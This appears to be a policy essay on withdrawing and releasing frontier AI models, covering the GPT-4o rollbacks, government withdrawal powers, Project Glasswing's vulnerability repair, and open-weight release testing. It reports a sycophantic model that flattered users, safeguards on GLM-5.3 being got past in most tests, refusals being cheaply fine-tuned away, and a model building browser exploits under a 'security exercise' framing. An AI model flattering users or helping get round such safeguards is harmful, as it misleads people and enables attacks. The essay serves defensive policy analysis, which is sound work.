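OpenAI reversed two decisions about its GPT-4o model in 2025, and the two cases differed mostly in what users wanted. On 25 April it finished releasing an update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had felt that the new version was slightly off, but the standard test results looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy.

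By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. That night it changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI was trying to avoid new faults. Few people objected. The update was only days old, and they already knew the version that replaced it.

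When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT for most users, though developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API. Many people protested. Some had built their working routines around the model, and others missed its warmth and treated it almost as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have it back, but free users did not regain access. He later called it a mistake to suddenly remove a model that people relied on.

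OpenAI switched GPT-4o off in ChatGPT without technical difficulty, but it couldn't keep the model off once enough paying customers objected. Restoring it was a reasonable commercial choice, because OpenAI was replacing an old product and had not declared it dangerous. But users who are attached to a model will probably protest just as loudly when it is withdrawn for safety reasons, especially if the provider can't publish the evidence without helping attackers. Managers should expect this and decide beforehand that complaints and cancelled subscriptions are not grounds for restoring the model.

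O'Brien and colleagues point to two earlier withdrawals that were much easier. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for other companies to build much on it. GPT-4o, by contrast, had been in use for more than a year. Wide distribution can also create dependence within days. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, but Anthropic had offered it to hundreds of millions of people, and customers such as GitLab had connected it to their own products.

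A provider can limit this dependence before it needs to withdraw anything. It can give each model an end date at launch, keep early stages small, and require a hospital or power company to show that it can work without the model for a day. It can also retire models gradually. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was still many people, but most of the others had moved to newer models by then. Such notice is impossible in an emergency, so customers who could not cope with a sudden loss should have a backup from the start.

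### Who can order a withdrawal

A developer can nearly always withdraw its own hosted model, and a cloud company that runs the model can refuse to keep running it. More recently, governments have claimed the power to force either to act.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice under export law telling one company that it immediately needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allows this use. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to foreign nationals from everywhere. It also treated using the model as receiving the technology. But users never see the weights, and regulators have traditionally classed cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover. The department could reply that users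 can copy a model's abilities through distillation. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the department's reading of the law.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the legal framework plausible on its face, most clearly for the weights. He notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not clearly cover it. He wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that his bureau still has tools to limit other companies' models. A provider that receives such an order has to comply before the courts decide whether it is lawful.

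The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large providers to maintain the ability to cut off users, suspend accounts and shut a model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action after a serious incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and could also go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not pause the order.

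The bill would also require the provider to preserve the weights and usage data and notify users. It calls for officials to consider milder measures and the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. These are good provisions that the June order lacked. However, the bill is mainly about models that escape their operators' control. A jailbreak that had caused no known harm would probably not qualify, so the government might still use export law in a case like Fable's.

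Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

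The Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with technical talks with providers and may use its formal powers if those fail to resolve its concerns, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Before it considers a withdrawal, it can demand documents, run its own evaluation of the model and require safeguards. It can also make a provider's promises legally binding. This process is fairer than a sudden demand for withdrawal but probably slower, and Christoph warns that the office has too few staff for its task. The formal dialogue is optional, though, so the Commission could request a withdrawal without it in an emergency.

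A European order would also be easier to carry out selectively, because it would apply to a market rather than to people of a particular nationality. Providers can block a country by IP address, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023 after its data protection authority objected to ChatGPT. Some users would get around the block with a VPN, but customers elsewhere would keep their access.

None of these powers extends to copies of the weights on other people's machines. The AI Act distinguishes withdrawing a product, which stops further supply, from recalling it, which aims to take what people already have out of service. The provider of a closed model can do both by turning off access. The Commission can make the publisher of an open-weight model take down the download page, but the publisher cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

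## Using the closed period to reduce harm

Keeping a dangerous model closed mainly gives defenders time, because a developer cannot switch off a comparable model that somebody else publishes. Any lasting protection comes from what defenders finish before the capability spreads. Suppose a hospital runs vulnerable software when a developer announces a closed model, and still runs it when anyone can download a model that is just as good at hacking. The delay postponed the danger, but after that the hospital is no safer than it would have been without the delay.

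Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that dangerous capabilities will spread because matching a leading model quickly becomes cheaper. She added that their first appearance gives everyone a warning and some time to prepare, which she called an adaptation buffer (also known as an adaptation period). *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and co-authors, had described how society can use such time to make a harmful use less likely, defend against it, or limit the damage afterwards. For cyberattacks, that could mean prosecuting attackers, fixing software and keeping backups. AI companies have concentrated on fixing software, where outsiders can count at least some of the results.

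### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find software flaws and write exploits (working attacks that use a flaw) better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

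Anthropic gave the model to the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to Apple, and to the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. The other launch partners were the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, and three sellers of network and security products: Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations responsible for critical software also got access. Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Starting with them made sense because one repair to Windows or Linux can protect everyone who installs it.

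In a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

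The count has since grown. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had produced another 5,500 verified flaws by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. The partner figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, because the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

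Nobody knows how many of these flaws defenders could have found without Mythos. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. Epoch AI warns that the rise could reflect the money spent on searching as much as the model's skill. It found clear evidence that Mythos was much better at writing exploits, but weaker evidence that it was better at finding flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

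If Epoch AI is right, defenders could have done much of the search for flaws with models already on sale. Keeping Mythos closed still mattered because it denied attackers a better way to turn flaws into working attacks while defenders searched.

### How many flaws have been fixed

Finding flaws soon became easier than repairing them. Anthropic or an outside security firm usually has to reproduce each flaw, check how serious it is and write a report. The affected software's maintainers then have to write and release a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

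Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its findings in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's figures from 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with those from 2 November.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
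| Fix released | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Fix installed by users | Not counted | Not counted |

About one reported flaw in eight therefore had a fix by November, though Anthropic may have missed some fixes because maintainers do not always announce them. Anthropic also notes that users may not have widely installed the fixes.

The security company VulnCheck judges the project much more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compares 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 37,966 as every hypothesis Claude produced before anyone checked it, and maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, where a flaw's identity stays hidden until its disclosure period ends,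 which may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629. VulnCheck also counted only 15 new fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's total rose by 208 over roughly the same time.

VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the findings is stronger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. Developers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess nine. Each mistaken report takes time that a maintainer could have spent fixing a real flaw.

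VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the figure could also mean that the repairs worked or that attackers were slow to start.

All these figures leave out most of Glasswing. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own software quietly, so outsiders cannot see how many of the partners' findings still need repair. Companies probably repair their own code faster than volunteers repair open-source code. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says much of that speed came from customers working on their own code. The open-source figures may therefore show Glasswing's slowest repairs, but those repairs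 matter because a great deal of other software depends on open-source code.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities* reported that OpenAI launched its rival programme on 11 May. Glasswing had begun with an unreleased model and a short list of organisations. Daybreak offered approved defenders OpenAI's models together with Codex Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws. OpenAI argued that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", since software everywhere needs defending.

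By June, OpenAI was focusing on fixing software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reports that the expansion centered on automating fixes and included the full release of GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders. Morris's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation* describes Patch the Planet, a joint effort with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source maintainers. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that more security firms could build its models into their services. A small clinic that would never apply for trusted access can then benefit through a security firm it already employs.

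Anthropic's narrow start suited a model with few equals, because each extra organisation could leak access. OpenAI's wider approach becomes more attractive as the closed period nears its end, when keeping the model from attackers matters less than reaching the remaining defenders. The two companies have moved closer together. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations and promised to shift support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

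Other companies are also fixing vulnerabilities. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October that Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, had fixed 400 in open-source software. These fixes are useful, but few compared with the 4,458 reports on Anthropic's dashboard that still had no recorded fix in November.

### How much a delay can achieve

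In a simple model, defenders know about a set of flaws on the first day of the closed period and fix half of the remaining ones every *h* days. If the period lasts *W* days, they fix a share of 1 − 2^(−W/h) of the flaws before it ends.

The table compares two closed periods. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about 14 days, and about 143 days passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. The last column assumes that defenders find flaws at a steady rate throughout the 143 days, so they have less time to repair the later ones.

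| Days to fix half the open flaws | Closed after 14 days | Closed after 143 days | Closed after 143 days, with steady discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (illustrative) | 15% | 81% | 51% |
| 180 (illustrative) | 5% | 42% | 23% |
| 260 (estimated from Anthropic's dashboard) | 4% | 32% | 17% |

On 22 May, 1,499 of the 1,596 reported flaws had no recorded fix. Over the next 164 days, the dashboard's total of fixes rose by 532. Even if all of those fixes were for flaws in the May group, 967 of the group, or 65%, would still be open, which gives the estimated halving time of about 260 days. Some of the fixes must have been for newer reports, which would make the true time longer. But some of the 1,499 were probably false alarms or duplicates that needed no fix, and Anthropic does not see every repair, so the true time could also be shorter.

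In May, Anthropic reported a much lower average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw. That average can include only the 75 flaws that already had a fix, out of 530 serious ones reported, so it reflects the quickest repairs.

Users also have to install the fixes. If defenders released fixes for 81% of flaws but only half of the affected machines had installed each one, about 40% of the original exposures would be gone. However, maintainers can remove a larger share of the danger than of the flaws by fixing the worst flaws first.

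Only the ratio of *W* to *h* matters in the formula, so repairing twice as fast protects as many people as doubling the delay. A developer has little influence over when a rival publishes an equivalent model, but it can pay for engineers to write and test fixes. A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should put less effort into restricting models and more into securing their systems, because everyone will eventually have a model as capable as Mythos 5. Better security keeps protecting people after restrictions stop working, but restrictions give them time to put it in place.

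Defenders also need to start before they know how long they have. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. By late September, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Glasswing had given defenders a head start but that similarly capable models had now arrived.

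### When a fix shows attackers where to look

A fix can put people at risk if it becomes public before they receive it. Open-source developers usually publish a code change before they release the finished update, and an attacker who reads the change may be able to work out what was wrong. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch AI's experiments on this gap. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out, between 17 September and 26 October. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to an attacker. It succeeded against all six versions, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Visitors would not have had to click on anything.

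Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment, or at least $17,000 per version. A criminal could spread such preparation over many attacks, so $1,000 is a better estimate of the cost of each later attack than of the first. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it.

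To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed an unpublished flaw as well as the public fixes. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder. Repairing a flaw that many attacks rely on can therefore protect users even while other flaws remain open.

GLM-5.3 did not manage a similar attack on Google's Chrome, although Epoch AI spent another $100,000 or so trying. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, the result shows that success against one browser does not automatically carry over to another.

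Finding flaws early can therefore increase the risk of attack if users are slow to install fixes. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers have a 0.01% chance per day of discovering and using a secret flaw, and a 1% chance per day of using it once its fix is public but not installed. If defenders don't find the flaw for three years, the chance that attackers use it in that time is about 10%. If defenders find it at once and users install the fix a week after it becomes public, the chance is about 7%. If users take a month, it rises to 26%. In this example, finding the flaw early reduces the risk only if users install the fix within about 11 days.

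Despite these numbers, searching for flaws early is still right, provided that the developer prepares the update before publishing the change. Once attackers have a model like GLM-5.3, they are more likely to find secret flaws themselves. If the daily chance of attackers finding a given flaw rose to 0.1%, an unrepaired flaw would have a 67% chance of being used within three years, and even the slow fix would be much better than none.

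Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them faster from test versions to the main release. Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Keeping a program's code secret protects it only partly, because Mythos can work backwards from a finished Windows update, as Anthropic has shown.

The same results weaken the protection users get from a delay in publishing the details of a flaw. Anthropic follows the industry's convention of publishing them 90 days after the flaw's discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to update before attackers can read an explanation of the flaw. If a cheap model can reconstruct that explanation from the fix, the delay protects users who are slow to update much less than it used to.

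### Who is left out

Glasswing's first partners included few organisations in power, water, healthcare or communications. The June expansion added some from each of these sectors, in more than 15 countries, and brought the total to about 200 partners. Anthropic said then that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best cyber tools. Glasswing had therefore reached at most about one in a thousand of them, less than three months before GLM-5.3's weights became public.

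Many of the others do not need to use the model themselves. A water company benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, as long as the company installs the repair. But it may also rely on old control software whose maker has gone out of business, or on a program written only for its own plant. No Glasswing partner is likely to fix those. Anthropic recommends basic measures that do not depend on a particular fix, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping thorough records of network activity. Small organisations could use the closed period to adopt these measures, though somebody may have to pay for the staff.

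Glasswing gave extra work to many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic's original $4 million in donations was small compared with its $100 million in credits, which can pay for Claude to draft a repair but not for a person to check it. Anthropic says it started a fund in August with another $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, partly to fix live flaws in widely used projects. Cash for reviewers would also be useful, because human review is the step that has held up the work.

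A provider can also share a closed model's results without sharing the model. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security now uses Mythos 5 to scan customers' code and returns a description of each flaw with a suggested fix. Customers never send the model their own instructions, so it is much harder for them to use it in an attack. The provider still has to check who owns the code, because an attacker could submit someone else's program and receive a list of its weaknesses.

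Vetted access can be similarly selective. The Hacker News reported a test of 50 attack tasks in which Claude Opus 5.5 with Defense Access blocked 46. With Red Team Access it blocked none and completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. Anthropic can therefore admit many more organisations to the defensive tier without giving each of them the model's full ability to attack.

### Biology has no patch to ship

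A developer cannot send everyone an update that protects them from a new disease. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval. A closed period of 143 days would have ended less than halfway through that time, before most people could have had a dose.

Glasswing's method of searching for weaknesses also transfers badly to biology. When Mythos finds a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla can fix it. If a biology model found a new way to cause an outbreak, there might be no comparable fix, and the finding would be dangerous. Asking vetted partners to collect thousands of such findings could make the world less safe.

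Some biological defences do run on software, and the method could work there. Companies that make DNA to order use programs to screen for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past some of these programs. They worked with the suppliers on improvements before publishing, as security researchers do with software flaws. The improved programs still missed some designs. A developer could give screening companies early access to a new biology model so that they could test and update their programs before anyone else used the model.

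Most other defences take longer. Public health agencies can monitor sewage for unfamiliar pathogens, and governments can stockpile protective masks and improve ventilation in public buildings. These measures work against many diseases, so the people carrying them out don't need to know which attack a model might make possible. But if half of the work took three years, only about 9% of it would be finished during a 143-day delay. A developer of biology models should therefore support this work well before it has a dangerous model, and plan for a much longer closed period than Mythos had.

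## Deciding whether to publish the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. The download page for Z.ai's latest model, *GLM-5.3*, lists 37 compressed versions made by other people. A developer therefore has to judge a model by what people could do with it for as long as copies exist. Some of those people will have better tools and training methods than anyone has today.

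### What to test before an open release

Testers can't tell from a model's refusal to plan an attack whether it could have planned one. Anyone who has the weights can train refusals away, so developers can fine-tune a "helpful-only" version to comply with every request and test that version for dangerous abilities.

In adversarial fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, as an attacker would. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published its gpt-oss models, and found that even the versions it had trained on biology and hacking stayed below the capability level it calls High.

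A developer can test what attackers could do with a modified version of its model, but the result depends on how hard the developer tries to modify it. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, reports that removing the model's safeguards costs about $1,200. A criminal group could spend a hundred times that on making the model better at hacking. A developer that spends a few thousand dollars on the test therefore learns mainly what amateurs could do.

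Standard tests can also understate what a skilled person could do with the model. In one of the tests Vonk describes, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in only 4% of tasks. But when one of Anthropic's researchers set it to work on a popular browser for a day, it found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. A developer should therefore give experts some time to use the model freely.

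If the developer left dangerous material out of the training data, it should check how easily users can put it back. They could fine-tune the model on the missing documents or include them in a prompt.

Outside evaluators should repeat the most important tests, because they have no stake in the launch. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, worked with its British counterpart to test Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its own choice on the target. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 such successes on the test's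 41 tasks. Kimi K3's failure to run its own code is more useful for a release decision than an overall score, because it identifies a kind of attack the model did not manage.

Finally, the developer should compare its model with models people can already download to estimate its marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing it would add. The comparison is fair only if the developer puts the same effort into each model. If it fine-tunes its own model for hacking, it should fine-tune the others for hacking too.

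When many developers rely on this comparison, small increases can add up. Suppose each of them accepts a model that is up to 5% better at hacking than the best open one. After 15 such releases, the hacking ability available to everyone could double, even though every model passed. A developer can see the cumulative change by also comparing its model with the best open one from a year earlier.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

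Since users can remove refusals, some researchers try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Thinking Machines thinks this could work in biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific findings about materials, conditions and results. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily deduce them, so a developer might be able to remove the documents without harming ordinary use.

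The company cites *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and co-authors, including researchers from EleutherAI, a research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models on it from scratch. The models did worse on tests of that subject and about as well on everything else. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail much sooner.

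The same study found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody gave it to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders a novice who doesn't know what to look for more than an expert who already has the documents. The models were about 400 times smaller than Moonshot's newest one, and Thinking Machines accepts that a more capable model might work out what the filter removed.

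Filtering training data seems less promising for hacking. Attacking software takes the same programming skills as debugging it, and a developer cannot remove those from a coding model. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but says the model's cyber abilities grew faster than expected, with the largest gains in exploiting flaws. Removing material about exploits might not have prevented those gains.

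A developer also has to decide early whether to filter the training data, because if it discovers a dangerous ability just before launch, it would have to repeat much of the training. And filtering takes knowledge away from honest users, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could give them access to an unfiltered version on its own servers and publish only the filtered one.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

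Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and promised to release the weights within two weeks. It probably released them on 28 August, though some accounts give the date as 25 August. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported on 29 August that Z.ai had announced the release of GLM-5.3's weights the evening before. The confusion may come from GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model whose weights Z.ai published first.

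Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 and wanted to use the time to limit the model's potential for attack while keeping its value for defence, according to a DoNews article. After two weeks of safety evaluation, it published the weights under a licence that requires a security review only when an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model as a service. This rule covers a few large cloud companies, which are unlikely to be the main source of misuse.

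The safeguards turned out to be weak. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Even at the lower rate, the safeguards give little protection, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had a 64% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

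Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others had found similar problems with Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's performance on safeguards and security mixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

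Better refusals would not have solved the main problem. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the published model.

Z.ai had a reason to withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 based on its own figures. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3, the best open-weight model in Z.ai's comparison, scored 32.2%. Releasing GLM-5.3 therefore clearly increased the attack capability that people could download. The download page gives the same scores as the launch announcement two weeks earlier, so it offers no evidence that the extra work made the model less capable of attacks. The page also omits the results of the safety evaluation. Z.ai does not appear to have said what finding would have led it to withhold the weights.

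The most detailed outside evidence came too late to affect the decision. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. In late October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios in tests by the security firm Irregular, more than any other open model the firm had tested. Z.ai could have given both organisations the model in August and waited for their findings.

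The release may still turn out to have done little harm. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that, by 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to *GLM-5.3*, according to an article by the web-hosting company Donweb. This is some evidence against the most dire warnings, but the weights had been public for less than six weeks, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

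### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the 21 tasks

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The weights were on Hugging Face by the morning of 5 November in China, when it was still 4 November in America. TechNode confirmed the release that day in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's unpublished test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without this filtering solved 90.5% of tasks, the released version 81.0%, and the older K3 33.3%. The released version therefore kept more than four-fifths of the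 unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

Moonshot also tested V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%. By this measure, the unfiltered Kimi would have been the best open model at exploiting flaws, and filtering lowered the released version's score to just below DeepSeek's. Moonshot's aim therefore implies withholding a model's weights if it scores higher than the best existing open model.

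But the test looks too small to support such fine distinctions. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, on which the models would have solved 19, 17, 7 and 18. If the test was that size, Kimi solved two fewer tasks after filtering, and DeepSeek's model differed from each version of Kimi by one task. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The scores also don't show how easily somebody could undo the filtering. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top, so filtering the new training data could not remove what K3 had already learned. The most relevant test would be to train the released model on hacking tasks and see whether its score returns to 90.5%. If that costs a few thousand dollars, the filtering protects people only from attackers who don't retrain the model.

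### Inkling

Thinking Machines had an easier decision because its Inkling models were not among the most capable. It ran its own tests of dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage.

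The company also fine-tuned helpful-only versions of both models. These gave no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and remained comparable to open models that people could already download. Thinking Machines did not consider this sufficient, so it also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make a harmful ability easier to use.

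This is the best-supported of the three releases. Both tests took place while Thinking Machines still had the only copy of the weights, so a finding by FAR.AI or a jump in a helpful-only version's scores could have changed the decision. However, the company describes training the models to comply and does not mention training them to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A determined attacker might therefore make Inkling more capable in those areas than the versions the company tested.

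| | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before publication | Two weeks for subscribers, with sensitive functions for vetted users | 12 days for anyone, through apps and an API | Early access for four outside testers |
| Evidence about danger | Safety evaluation whose results are not on the download page | Score on an unpublished internal test | Internal and outside tests, and helpful-only versions |
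| Compared with open models | Clearly better at exploiting flaws | Slightly below DeepSeek's model | Comparable |
| Finding that could have stopped release | None named | By implication, a score above the best open model's | Dangerous abilities beyond those of existing open models |
| Date promised in advance | Within two weeks of 14 August | By 4 November | None mentioned in the company's account |

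Inkling's release does not show what Thinking Machines would do with a model that failed. The company says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

### What waiting is worth

An example shows why a developer might wait even when it expects publication to do more good than harm. Suppose there are two periods, and open weights are worth 10 to society in each period if the model is safe, while API access is worth 6. There is a 10% chance that the model is harmful, in which case having its weights public in the second period causes a net loss of 100. At the end of the first period, the developer learns whether the model is harmful.

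| Choice | First period | Second period if safe (90%) | Second period if harmful (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 | −100 | 9 |
| Offer an API, then publish only if safe | 6 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Offer an API, then publish regardless | 6 | 10 | −100 | 5 |

Publishing now has an expected value of 9, so a developer that considered only whether to publish would go ahead. Waiting is worth 15, because it gives up 4 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 10 (a 10% chance of losing 100). The gain comes from the developer being able to act on what it learns. With these payoffs, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm exceeds 4%.

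The example assumes that API use does no harm in the first period, that nobody steals the weights, and that the developer learns for certain whether the model is harmful. It treats both periods as equally important and counts a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as losing a benefit of 10. It also assumes that the developer withdraws a harmful model completely. If the API could safely continue, waiting would be worth another 0.6. The example also assumes that no rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

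The least realistic of these assumptions is that the first period is certain to reveal a harmful model. If it does so with probability *d*, waiting is worth 5 + 10*d*, so it beats immediate publication only if *d* is above 40%. If a developer offers an API for a few weeks but hardly studies how people use it, *d* could easily be lower than that.

False alarms matter less, because a developer that wrongly keeps a safe model closed for the second period still gets 6 instead of 10. Even if test errors led it to hold back a third of safe models, the expected loss would be only 1.2.

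The values in the table are for society, and a company's may differ. A company that gains customers and attention from an open release but suffers little of the harm from an attack will prefer to publish at once. This is a reason to involve outsiders in the decision.

### Announcing the date in advance

In the last row of the table, the developer has already decided to publish. It waits, learns that the model is harmful and publishes anyway, which is worse than publishing at once. Such a delay can still make sense if it gives defenders time to prepare, but in this example their preparation would have to reduce the loss by at least 40%. By the estimates for software repair above, two weeks is enough to fix only 4 to 15% of known flaws, although a short delay also has smaller drawbacks than a long one.

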